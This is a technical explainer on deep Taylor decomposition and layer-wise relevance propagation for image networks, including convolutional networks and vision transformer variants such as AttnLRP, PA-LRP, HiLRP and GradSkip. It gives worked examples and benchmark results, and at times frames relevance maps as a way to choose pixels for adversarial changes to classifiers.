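*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* shows that, for every ReLU network without biases, simple Taylor decomposition gives gradient × input when the root is a blank image. Shrinking an image towards zero doesn't change which neurons are active, so a root very close to zero has the same gradient as the image itself. (At exactly zero the gradient is undefined.) Simple Taylor decomposition with this root is therefore the same as LRP with the basic rule.

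In the third row, the root lies in a different linear piece of the network. As the second pixel falls from 2 to 0, the score falls by 1 for each unit. Then h₂ switches off, and the score falls by 2 for each unit until it reaches zero at a pixel value of −1. The expansion applies the steeper slope to the whole distance of 3, so it assigns the pixel a relevance of 6, although the score is 4.

### The nearest root as an adversarial change

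Within one linear piece, the shortest way to a root follows the gradient downhill. The gradient of the three-pixel network is (5, 1, −3), and its squared length is 25 + 1 + 9 = 35. Lowering the score by 4 takes a step of 4/35 times the gradient:

x̃ = (1, 2, 1) − (4/35) · (5, 1, −3) ≈ (0.43, 1.89, 1.34).

Both hidden neurons are still active at this point, with h₁ = 1.4 and h₂ = 2.8, so f = 2.8 − 2.8 = 0 and the expansion has no remainder. The first pixel has fallen by 0.57, so its relevance is 5 × 0.57 = 2.86. The second pixel's relevance is 0.11. The third pixel has risen by 0.34, so its relevance is (−3) × (−0.34) = 1.03.

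The third pixel receives positive relevance, although its presence counts against class A, because it is darker than the third pixel of the nearest root. An attacker should brighten this pixel, but the relevance alone does not show whether to brighten or darken it.

This is a general feature of nearest roots. Montavon and colleagues note that for a smooth function, the gradient at the nearest root points in the same direction as x − x̃. Each pixel's relevance is therefore proportional to its squared gradient at the root, so no pixel can receive negative relevance. The result is a sensitivity map computed at the edge of the class instead of at the image.

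Montavon and colleagues also derive ordinary sensitivity from a Taylor expansion, using a reference point a tiny step from the image in the direction opposite the gradient. In the three-pixel network, a step of 0.01 times the gradient gives relevances of 0.25, 0.01 and 0.09. These add up to 0.35. The other 3.65 of the score is not assigned to any pixel because the reference point is not a root.

The step from the image to the nearest root is also the smallest change, measured by L2, that takes the image to the decision boundary. Its length here is 4/√35, or about 0.68, and a slightly longer step in the same direction makes the network choose class B. Szegedy and colleagues searched for such minimal changes in 2013 to construct adversarial examples, and Montavon and colleagues cite that paper for the search for the nearest root. The two searches are the same only if f = 0 is the boundary between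 two classes. In a network with many classes, a single logit can pass through zero without changing the label, so f would have to be the difference between two logits.

### Why the method failed on deep networks

Because nearest roots are linked to adversarial examples, they are useful to an attacker but nearly useless as explanations. In a deep network, the closest root can look identical to the original image. Bach and colleagues saw in 2015 that such a root gives an uninformative map, because the difference between the image and the root, x − x̃, is a faint pattern spread over the image rather than a removed object. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* attributes this partly to the large number of pixels, whose tiny effects add up.

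The search is also hard. A program has to minimise the distance to x while keeping the score at zero and every pixel within its legal range. The search requires many evaluations of the network and its gradient, and it may stop at a root that is not the nearest one. Montavon and colleagues found that root searches required too much computation for the ImageNet networks they wanted to explain.

Even with a suitable root, the gradient may be too noisy to use. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* demonstrates this with a video of an athlete lifting a barbell, in which the gradient of the VGG16 network's "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score itself. In the worst case, the number of places where a ReLU network's gradient jumps grows exponentially with its depth. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) consider the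 more general problem to be that the expansion is exact only while the root stays in the same linear piece as the image. In a deep network, these pieces can be tiny.

### One expansion per neuron

Montavon and colleagues replaced the single expansion of the whole network with a separate, much simpler one for each neuron. They named the method deep Taylor decomposition. Their starting point is a network with one layer of ReLU neurons, which detect features, and an output that adds them up:

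x_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j), x_k = Σ_j x_j, with b_j ≤ 0.

The output has relevance R_k = x_k, where x_k = Σ_j x_j is the sum of the detection neurons' outputs. Dividing this relevance among the neurons requires a root, a point where the sum is zero. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the only root is where every x_j is zero. The output rises by 1 for each unit of x_j, so neuron j receives R_j = x_j.

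The next step divides R_j among the pixels. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on. For an active one, the method moves from the image x in a straight line until the neuron's total input reaches zero. If v is the direction of this line, the root is

x̃ = x − t · v, with t = R_j / Σ_i v_i w_ij.

On the active side of the ReLU, the gradient of R_j with respect to pixel i is simply w_ij. Multiplying it by the distance x_i − x̃_i = t · v_i gives the message to that pixel:

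R_i←j = (v_i w_ij / Σ_i′ v_i′ w_i′j) · R_j.

Each rule in this family comes from choosing a particular direction v in this formula. Sixt and Landgraf point out that almost any direction leads to a root. Montavon and colleagues narrow the choice by requiring the root to be an input the layer could receive.

**Any real number.** If the inputs can take any value, the nearest root is available. It lies in the direction of the weights, v_i = w_ij, which gives the w² rule:

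R_i←j = (w_ij² / Σ_i′ w_i′j²) · R_j.

The pixel values do not appear in these shares. They influence the map only through R_j.

**Zero or more.** The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, and the nearest root may violate this limit. The z⁺ rule instead shrinks the inputs with positive weights towards zero and leaves the others alone, so v_i = x_i if w_ij is positive and 0 otherwise:

R_i←j = (x_i w_ij⁺ / Σ_i′ x_i′ w_i′j⁺) · R_j.

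Here w_ij⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. At the far end of the line, only inputs with negative weights remain. Since the bias is not positive, the neuron outputs zero there, so the line contains a root. For non-negative inputs, this rule is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

**Between a lowest and a highest value.** Pixels have a legal range from l_i to h_i, which Montavon and colleagues assume to include zero. The z^B rule, which Zennit's users know as the box rule, moves each pixel towards the end of its range that suits the neuron least. That is l_i for a positive weight and h_i for a negative one:

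R_i←j = (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / (Σ_i′ x_i′ w_i′j − l_i′ w_i′j⁺ − h_i′ w_i′j⁻) · R_j.

The hidden neuron h₁ of the three-pixel network has the weights (2, 1, −1) and outputs 3 for the image (1, 2, 1). The following table shows how different rules divide a relevance of 3 among its inputs when pixels range from −2 to 2. It includes the basic rule, which follows from moving straight towards the blank image.

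| Rule | Direction v | Root point | Relevances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (1, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, −1) |
| w² | (2, 1, −1) | (0, 1.5, 1.5) | (2, 0.5, 0.5) |
| z⁺ | (1, 2, 0) | (0.25, 0.5, 1) | (1.5, 1.5, 0) |
| z^B | (3, 4, −1) | (0.18, 0.91, 1.27) | (1.64, 1.09, 0.27) |

Like the nearest root of the whole network, the w² and z^B rules give the third pixel positive relevance because it could be brighter, which would lower h₁. The z⁺ rule gives it zero relevance because the pixel has the same value in the root as in the image. The gamma rule also belongs to this family. Its direction is (1 + γ)x_i for positive weights and x_i for negative ones, and Sixt and Landgraf note that the rule approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows.

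### Conservation and positivity

Montavon and colleagues judge their rules by conservation and positivity (no pixel receives negative relevance), and they call a map with both properties consistent. If the network detects no object and the score is zero, a consistent map must be zero at every pixel, whereas a map that is only conservative could contain large positive and negative values that cancel.

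The w², z⁺ and z^B rules are provably consistent for the one-layer network, each within its own input domain. They conserve relevance because their denominators make the shares of each neuron's relevance add up to 1. The pixels together therefore receive Σ_j R_j, which equals Σ_j x_j, the score. A negative bias absorbs no relevance because it does not appear in the denominator.

For positivity, every numerator must be zero or more. This is obvious for w_ij², and also for x_i w_ij⁺ when x_i is not negative. The numerator of the z^B rule can be rewritten as

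(x_i − l_i) · w_ij⁺ + (x_i − h_i) · w_ij⁻.

The first product has two factors that are zero or more, and the second has two that are zero or less, so neither product is negative. If all the numerators of a neuron are zero, the fraction is undefined. In that case, no pixel contributes positively to the neuron and its bias is not positive, so it has no relevance to divide.

Consistency is a weak test of a map. Montavon and colleagues point out that a map would pass it by spreading the score evenly over all pixels or by assigning the whole score to the first pixel. Positivity also assumes that nothing in the image is evidence against the class, which is often false. It requires all relevances to have the same sign, a property that Bach and colleagues had criticised in an early example.

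In the three-pixel network, the drawback is that the relevance maps leave out everything that passes through h₂. The network's output subtracts h₂, so it is not quite of the one-layer type, but the rules still apply. The z⁺ rule assigns the whole score of 4 to h₁ and nothing to h₂. Using z⁺ again for the pixels gives (2, 2, 0), and using z^B instead gives about (2.18, 1.45, 0.36).

An attacker who may change only one pixel would learn little from (2, 2, 0), which ties the first two pixels. Lowering the first pixel below 0.2 makes the network choose class B, but no legal value of the second pixel does, because both hidden neurons switch off before the score can turn negative. The z^B map ranks the first pixel higher, though by a much smaller margin than the nearest-root map, which assigns 2.86 to the first pixel and 0.11 to the second.

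Dividing the score neuron by neuron makes the map more stable. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* shows this with a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two non-negative inputs. For the inputs (1, 0.99), simple Taylor decomposition gives (1, 0), and for (0.99, 1) it gives (0, 1), so a small change in the inputs moves all the relevance from one to the other. Deep Taylor decomposition gives about (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505). The tutorial also moves a handwritten 2 across the input of an MNIST network. The score varies fairly little, but the sensitivity and simple Taylor maps change sharply, while the deep Taylor maps change reasonably smoothly.

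### A digit beside a distractor

Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on pairs of MNIST digits placed side by side in an image of 28 × 56 pixels. The network had to detect whether an image contained a digit from 0 to 3. In positive examples, the other digit was a distractor from 4 to 9. The network had 400 hidden neurons and one output. They trained it to output 100 for images with a target digit and 0 for the others, and kept all biases at or below zero. In a good map, the relevance should fall on the target digit and not on the distractor.

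They compared four maps. They approximated the nearest root by the closest point at which the score fell below a tenth of its original value.

| Map | What the researchers observed | Conservative? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Uneven, with much relevance at the empty image border | No |
| Nearest root | Selective but incomplete | No, loses a large part of the score |
| Deep Taylor, w² | Blurred, not fully aligned with the digit | Yes |
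| Deep Taylor, z^B | Blurred, but complete and well aligned | Yes |

All four maps placed most of their relevance on the correct digit. The w² rule's poorer alignment is consistent with its formula, which distributes relevance by weights alone, regardless of where the ink is. The z^B rule also uses the pixel values and their range, which ran from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. Under this rule, a neuron assigns no relevance to a black pixel with a positive weight, but it assigns positive relevance to one with a negative weight, because white ink there would have weakened the neuron. The z^B rule can therefore mark gaps in a digit that gradient × input leaves blank when black has the value zero.

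The evidence for the deep Taylor maps is weaker than the table suggests. The conservation results confirm what the proofs already guarantee, and the remarks on blur and alignment are the researchers' visual impressions. The researchers did not alter the highlighted pixels to see whether the network's output changed.

### Relevance models for deeper networks

In the one-layer network, the relevance of each hidden neuron is a known function of the pixels. In a deeper network, it also depends on all the layers above, so there is no simple function to expand. Montavon and colleagues therefore introduced relevance models, which are functions that predict a neuron's relevance from the activations in a lower layer and are simple enough to decompose.

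Their first version, the min-max model, is a small additional network. It has the same form as the one-layer network:

y_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i v_ij + a_j), R̂_k = Σ_j y_j.

The bias a_j is never positive and depends on the relevances in the layer above. It can keep y_j at zero when a feature is present in the image but the higher layers have detected no object it belongs to. Training adjusts the model's weights until the predicted relevance R̂_k is close to the true R_k. The one-layer rules then apply to the model, and relevance is conserved to within the prediction error.

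Training extra models for a large network is laborious, so the second version does without them. It assumes that a neuron's relevance is its output times a positive constant, R_k = x_k c_k. At the top of the network this is true with c_k = 1. Putting the constant inside the ReLU gives

R_k = max(0, Σ_j x_j (w_jk c_k) + b_k c_k),

which is again a one-layer neuron, with rescaled weights and bias. When a rule divides this relevance, c_k appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so nobody needs to know its value.

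The argument must then work one layer further down. After the z⁺ rule, the relevance of neuron j is

R_j = x_j c_j, with c_j = Σ_k w_jk⁺ R_k / Σ_j′ x_j′ w_j′k⁺.

The factor c_j is again positive. It is not strictly constant, but *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* argues that x_j affects it only weakly, through two nested sums over many neurons. The process can therefore continue down to the pixels, but it requires the z⁺ rule in all layers except the first. The w² and z^B rules do not produce relevances of the form x_j c_j, so they can be used only in the first layer, where the process ends.

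The approximation is rough in the three-pixel network. The relevance of h₁ is 4 and its output is 3, so c is 4/3. Lowering the first pixel to 0.9 reduces h₁ to 2.8. If c were constant, the relevance would fall to 3.73, but it falls to 3.5. Larger networks have more neurons to average over, though Sixt and Landgraf dispute the assumption of a constant c there too, on theoretical grounds.

Montavon and colleagues tested both models on the distractor task with a network of two detection-pooling layers. Sensitivity and whole-network Taylor decomposition now gave noisy, incomplete maps. The two deep Taylor versions still marked the target digit, and their maps looked about equally good, so the extra training brought no visible benefit. The training-free version also conserved relevance exactly, while the trained one did so only approximately.

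### From MNIST to ImageNet

The training-free version was fast enough for the ImageNet networks CaffeNet and GoogleNet. Montavon and colleagues used the z^B rule in the first layer and the z⁺ rule in the layers above it. The theory rules out positive biases, but these networks had them, so Montavon and colleagues treated the biases as additional neurons that can receive relevance. The pixels may therefore receive less than the whole score.

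The maps covered whole objects, while sensitivity was concentrated on a few pixels. The maps marked a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the wheels of a motorbike, and both frogs in a picture of two. When the object was hard to separate from the background, as with sheep against a background of the same colour or a scooter in a busy street, much of the relevance fell on the background. In a picture of a volcano, the relevance lay on both sides of the outline, which makes sense because a network can only detect an edge from the contrast between its two sides.

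Montavon and colleagues also compared these maps with LRP under the alpha-beta and epsilon rules. Deep Taylor decomposition produced similar-looking maps across networks with no settings to adjust, while LRP needed different settings each time. The setting α = 2, which suited CaffeNet, produced maps that were too sparse on GoogleNet and contained much negative relevance on MNIST. With good settings, however, LRP produced sharper maps than deep Taylor and assigned very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. The researchers acknowledged this advantage but could not yet explain it.

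The deep Taylor rules give more stable maps, while the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 gives sharper, signed ones. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends the deep Taylor rules by default and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 if the maps are too diffuse or negative relevance is needed. It also advises people who plan to use these maps to train the network with biases at or below zero and to prefer sum or average pooling to max pooling. For pooling layers, it divides relevance in proportion to the activations, so that the map does not change abruptly when a different neuron has the largest activation.

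Researchers still use both parts of the method. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) builds a relevance model for classifiers that compare an input with stored examples. As in the training-free model, it holds the complicated factors of a relevance constant, keeps one factor that depends linearly on the input, and expands the result around a reference point. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) applies the approach to networks that combine several sensors, and notes that every user of deep Taylor decomposition has to choose a root point and decide how to share out the part of a neuron's output that the expansion leaves in a constant term.

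*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) derives the classical propagation rules from entropy, without Taylor's theorem. The derivation takes a reference value for each connection from the forward pass and finds the division of relevance whose proportions deviate least from these values. Exactly one division matches them and satisfies the constraints, and it has the usual form of a share multiplied by the neuron's relevance. This method needs no root point, but someone still has to choose the reference values, and different values give different maps.

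## Relevance propagation in vision transformers

The LRP and deep Taylor rules for convolutional networks assume that a neuron adds up its inputs using fixed weights. Vision transformers also multiply together values that each depend on the image. Under the convolutional rules, relevance can then disappear, double or grow without limit, so transformers need their own rules.

### Patches, attention and position embeddings

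A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses a linear layer to turn each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. ViT-B/16, the network in many of the experiments below, divides a 224 × 224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so the network adds a position embedding to each one, a list of numbers that identifies the patch's place in the grid. ViT-B/16 also has a class token, which belongs to no patch, and the last layer computes the logits from this token.

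The tokens pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. The attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token. The product of one token's query with another's key gives an attention score. Softmax turns a token's scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values under these weights:

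A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = AV.

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Several attention heads do this in parallel. Skip connections add each layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's numbers from each number and divides the results by the standard deviation.

### Where the old rules fail

Suppose a token gives two others the attention scores 1.10 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the two tokens' values are 4 and −4, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2. Let the output's relevance also be 2.

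The basic rule can treat the weights as fixed and assign 3 and −1 to the values, or treat the values as fixed and assign 3 and −1 to the weights. Both the weights and the values depend on the image, so both should receive relevance, but applying the rule both ways gives a total of 4 instead of 2. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that this doubling occurs whenever the epsilon rule or the z⁺ rule treats each factor in turn as fixed.

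Softmax causes a different problem because its outputs are positive even when all its inputs are zero, as if it had a built-in bias. Some earlier methods passed each attention weight's relevance straight to its score. The second score in the example would then have a relevance of −1 and a value of 0, and the next rule would divide by that zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this on a language model, the relevances reached about 10¹⁵, compared with at most 4 under their own rules.

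Layer normalisation removes relevance because multiplying all of a token's values by the same positive number leaves the normalised token unchanged, so gradient × input sums to zero over the token. In a Taylor expansion at the input, the constant term absorbs more than 99% of the relevance at the usual settings.

Skip connections conserve relevance but can still produce extreme values, because they may add numbers that nearly cancel. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) attributes this to transformers' activation functions, which can output negative values.

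### Combining relevance with attention gradients

Chefer and colleagues addressed these problems by rescaling. After each product or skip connection, they scale the relevances of the two inputs so that together they match the relevance of the output. In ordinary layers they propagate relevance only along non-negative contributions. They then build the map from the attention layers:

1. In every block, multiply the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, keep the positive results and average over the heads.
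2. Add the identity matrix to represent the skip connection.
3. Multiply the matrices of all blocks together.
4. Take the row that belongs to the class token, which has one score per patch, and enlarge the 14 × 14 grid to the size of the image.

An older method, attention rollout, uses the same matrix product with plain attention weights and no relevance.

To compare the methods, Chefer and colleagues masked pixels in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and measured the area under ViT-B/16's accuracy curve. If a method ranks pixels well, this area should be small when the most relevant pixels are masked first and large when the least relevant are masked first. Plain LRP with the z⁺ rule scored 41.9% and 43.5% respectively, so its ranking was almost useless. Attention rollout scored 20.1% and 53.1%, and the new method scored 17.0% and 54.2%.

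However, the new maps do not divide up the logit. Achtibat and colleagues point out that multiplying relevance by a gradient approximates a squared relevance, and that the method discards all evidence against the class. Chefer's group later found that using only gradients and attention weights, without the relevances, worked better in some attention layers.

### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

Ali, Schnake and colleagues returned to propagating relevance all the way to the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Their method, conservative propagation or CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. The attention layer then becomes a linear layer, and all the relevance flows to the values. It also treats the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant, so the division becomes a fixed rescaling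 that passes relevance on unchanged.

The drawback of CP-LRP is that it assigns no relevance to queries and keys. Its map shows which patches supplied the information but not why the network attended to them. An attacker can change a prediction by redirecting attention, and CP-LRP does not measure that effect.

Achtibat and colleagues included it in AttnLRP, using Taylor expansions of the individual operations:

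- **Products.** Each factor receives half the relevance. A product is zero if either factor is zero, so both are equally necessary.
- **Softmax.** An expansion at the actual input gives R_i = x_i (R′_i − s_i Σ_j R′_j), where x_i is an attention score, s_i the resulting attention weight and R′_i the relevance of that weight. The constant term keeps the remainder.
- **Layer normalisation.** Relevance passes through unchanged, as in CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues show that this follows from an expansion around zero.

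In the example, halving assigns relevance of 1.5 and −0.5 to the two values, and the same to the two weights. The first attention score then receives 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1) = 0.82. The second receives zero because the score itself is zero, which prevents the explosion.

| Method | Value 1 | Value 2 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule for both factors, softmax ignored | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
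| CP-LRP | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0 | 1.82 |

Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on 3,200 ImageNet images by setting pixels to zero, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order. The table gives the average gap between the class logits in the two orders, so higher is better. The ViT-L networks are larger than ViT-B/16, and ViT-L/32 uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels. KernelSHAP is a much slower method that removes random combinations of image regions 2,000 times per image.

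| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

The largest improvement comes from changing the rule for the linear layers. On ViT-B/16, replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule, which gives positive contributions extra weight, more than doubles CP-LRP's score. AttnLRP's rules for softmax and products add only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues therefore recommend skipping the softmax in standard vision transformers when speed matters.

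The best gamma settings found by search were 0.25 for the layer that takes in the patches and 0.05 for most linear layers, with the epsilon rule used in the linear layers of the attention module. Other networks may need different values.

The removal order that matters most to an attacker starts with the most relevant pixels. With this order on ViT-B/16, the class logit averaged 1.48 during removal when AttnLRP ranked the pixels, compared with 3.63 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

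### Relevance for position embeddings

The input to the first block is the sum of a patch's embedding and its position embedding. The LRP methods described so far discard the relevance assigned to the position embedding. If the patch embedding contributes 3 and the position embedding contributes 1 to a number with a relevance of 4, only 3 of that relevance reaches the pixels.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) treat positions as inputs too in *Revisiting LRP*. Their method, PA-LRP, uses AttnLRP's rules inside the network and applies the epsilon rule to the sum at the bottom. The epsilon rule gives the position the missing 1.

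Some transformers instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. For these, PA-LRP also assigns relevance to the rotations in every layer. A patch's final score is the sum of the positive relevances of its content and its position. The propagation rules conserve relevance, but this sum leaves out the negative part, so the final scores may not add up to the logit.

Bakish and colleagues tested PA-LRP on ImageNet with three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer that needs less training data than the original ViT. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve, in per cent, for explanations of the predicted class.

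| Network | Least relevant first: AttnLRP | PA-LRP | Most relevant first: AttnLRP | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | 52.2 | 55.0 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| DeiT-Small | 50.7 | 53.5 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 43.8 | 50.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

PA-LRP was consistently better than AttnLRP at identifying patches the network did not need. It was worse at finding the decisive patches in three of six comparisons, counting those in which the researchers explained the correct class rather than the predicted one. One possible reason is that position relevance marks locations the network treats as likely to contain evidence, whatever the patch there contains. DeiT adds the same position embeddings to every image, so an attacker cannot change them by changing pixels.

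### Hierarchical transformers

Many newer vision transformers merge patches as they go deeper or restrict attention to small windows. AttnLRP has no rules for these operations. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, avoid writing new rules for each architecture by sorting every operation into one of four types:

| Type | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections, convolutions, patch merging | Gamma rule |
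| Product of two activations | Attention weights times values | Treat one factor as constant |
| Normalisation or gate | Softmax, layer normalisation | Treat the divisor or gate as constant |
| Rearrangement | Splitting into windows, shifting | Move the relevance with its token |

Patch merging joins four neighbouring tokens into one long vector and multiplies it by a weight matrix. Relevance propagation can treat this step as a linear map, dividing the merged token's relevance among the vector's entries and returning each entry's share to the token that entry came from. Relevance is conserved through the whole network if every step conserves it.

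Nishankar and colleagues checked this on 100 images per network, comparing HiLRP with AttnLRP applied without the extra rules. The sums in the table are the total pixel relevance divided by the logit, so exact conservation would give 1. The hit rate is the share of images where the most relevant pixel lies on the object.

| Network | HiLRP sum | HiLRP hit rate | AttnLRP sum | AttnLRP hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
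| Swin-B | 0.77 | 0.96 | 3.08 | 0.98 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Even HiLRP's pixel relevances add up to only 13% to 77% of the logit. The individual token operations conserve relevance exactly in the researchers' high-precision reference code, but the gamma rule loses relevance in the convolutions and the patch-embedding layer.

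AttnLRP's hit rates are high even though four of its maps sum to zero. A map can therefore rank pixels well without dividing up the score, and an attacker needs only the ranking. But such a map can't show how much of the score a region accounts for. High hit rates are also easier to achieve on these photographs because the objects are large and central.

If the program misses even one normalisation layer, relevance sums to zero without any error message, so HiLRP's code checks for this and stops if it happens.

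HiLRP treats attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does, because this conserves more relevance. In a comparison, constant weights retained 82% of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 29%. Achtibat and colleagues would attribute the missing relevance to the constant term. The softmax rule located objects better on ViT-B, so it may still suit an attacker even though it conserves less.

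Perturbation tests did not settle which method was best. Nishankar and colleagues used Faithfulness Correlation, a common measure of whether hiding more relevant regions changes the prediction more. Across 118 combinations of network and method, its average stayed between −0.07 and 0.09, well within the typical spread of 0.23 between images. Hiding a single region hardly changes these networks' predictions.

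They therefore compared the maps with Shapley values, which measure a region's average effect as regions are added in many different orders. HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.53 on a small Swin network, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image, reached only 0.19 to 0.28. Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's activations by their gradients, matched HiLRP on Swin within the margin of error but fell to 0.08 on EfficientViT-B2.

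### Gradient-skipping propagation

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) focuses on two things that earlier methods simplify: attention heads differ in importance, and some blocks change a token very little, so most of its information travels along the skip connection.

Their method, GradSkip, takes each block's outputs, gradients and attention weights. It starts by giving every patch token in the last layer a share of relevance in proportion to the size of its activations and gradients. It then weights the heads in each block, half by how strongly their attention coincides with large gradients and half by how narrowly they focus. Finally, it splits the relevance between the attention path and the skip connection:

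R_lower = β · WᵀR + (1 − β) · R.

W is the weighted attention matrix. The fraction β depends on how large the block's output is relative to its input, with each measured by the size of gradient times activation. If the output is three times as large as the input, β is 0.75, and a quarter of the relevance stays with its token. GradSkip rescales the result to keep the total the same from block to block. This total gives no information about the logit. No patch can receive negative relevance.

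Buratti and colleagues tested GradSkip on 5,000 ImageNet images. The insertion–deletion score is high if the output rises quickly as the most relevant pixels appear and falls quickly as they disappear. MUTEX is a slower method that masks parts of the image. The table gives the scores when average-coloured pixels replace the missing ones, and how many billion operations each map takes on ViT-Base.

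| Method | ViT-Base | DeiT-Base | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.47 | 69 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1,003 |
| PA-LRP | 0.32 | 0.35 | 68 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.31 | 67 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.29 | 378 |
| CP-LRP | 0.26 | 0.28 | 67 |

GradSkip's lead depends on the threshold that removes weak heads. Without it, the method's score on ViT-Base drops to 0.37. Buratti and colleagues chose the threshold on ImageNet's validation set, which also supplied the test images, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

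The LRP scores are also uncertain. In this study, AttnLRP's most relevant point fell on the object in 48% of images on ViT-Base, while Nishankar and colleagues measured 78% on ViT-B. The two studies used different images and annotations, but a gap this large suggests that the settings or the code differed too. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method applied LRP rules only inside the attention layers, so maps attributed to the same method can differ.

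### From patches to pixels

For ViT-B/16, GradSkip and the method of Chefer and colleagues produce one score per patch, which is 196 scores for 50,176 pixels. Enlarging the map to the image's size smooths it but adds no information about the 256 pixels within each patch. An attacker limited to changing ten pixels can use the map to choose a patch, but needs something else, such as the gradient, to choose the pixels inside it.

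AttnLRP and HiLRP continue through the patch-embedding layer and score individual pixels, so the relevance within a patch depends heavily on the rule for that layer. Achtibat and colleagues saw a checkerboard pattern along the patch grid in the maps of almost every method they compared, most clearly for the attention-based methods.

When the task is only to rank patches, the choice of method may matter less. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) removed the 196 patches of ImageNet images one at a time, starting with the most important, and measured the area under ViT-B/16's accuracy curve, where lower is better. The method of Chefer and colleagues scored 0.174. The paper's own method, BiCAM, which combines attention with gradients and keeps negative contributions, scored 0.165, and an older method of this kind, AG-CAM, did slightly better at 0.161. Attention rollout, which uses neither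 gradients nor relevance, was the weakest at 0.205.

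## Whether relevance maps depend on the class and on the whole network

Some of the most common LRP rules can produce maps that neatly cover the object but don't differ between classes or change when someone retrains the network's last layers. An attacker who wants a network to label a zebra as an elephant needs different maps for the two classes to see which pixels favour each animal, and an auditor who retrains the last layers needs a map that changes with them.

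In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explained VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph. They used the z⁺ rule, which passes relevance only along positive contributions. After they scaled both maps to the range from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference between them was only 0.000371.

### How positive shares wash out the class

Passing relevance down one layer multiplies it by a matrix. Each neuron in the upper layer has a column listing the shares of its relevance that go to the neurons below. Under the z⁺ rule, no share is negative. Passing relevance down several layers multiplies it by the product of their matrices.

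Suppose every layer has two neurons. The upper left neuron gives 70% of its relevance to the lower left neuron and 30% to the lower right one, while the upper right neuron gives 40% and 60%. The matrix is then

M = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6],

with a semicolon between its rows. Class A starts with all its relevance on the left neuron and class B with all of it on the right.

| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B | Gap between left neurons |
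|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 6 | (0.5717, 0.4283) | (0.5710, 0.4290) | 0.0007 |

The maps for the two classes start with nothing in common, but after six layers they differ by only about 0.0007 at each neuron. Each step mixes the two columns of M in positive proportions, so the result lies between them. Sixt and colleagues picture the columns as the edges of a cone that narrows with every multiplication.

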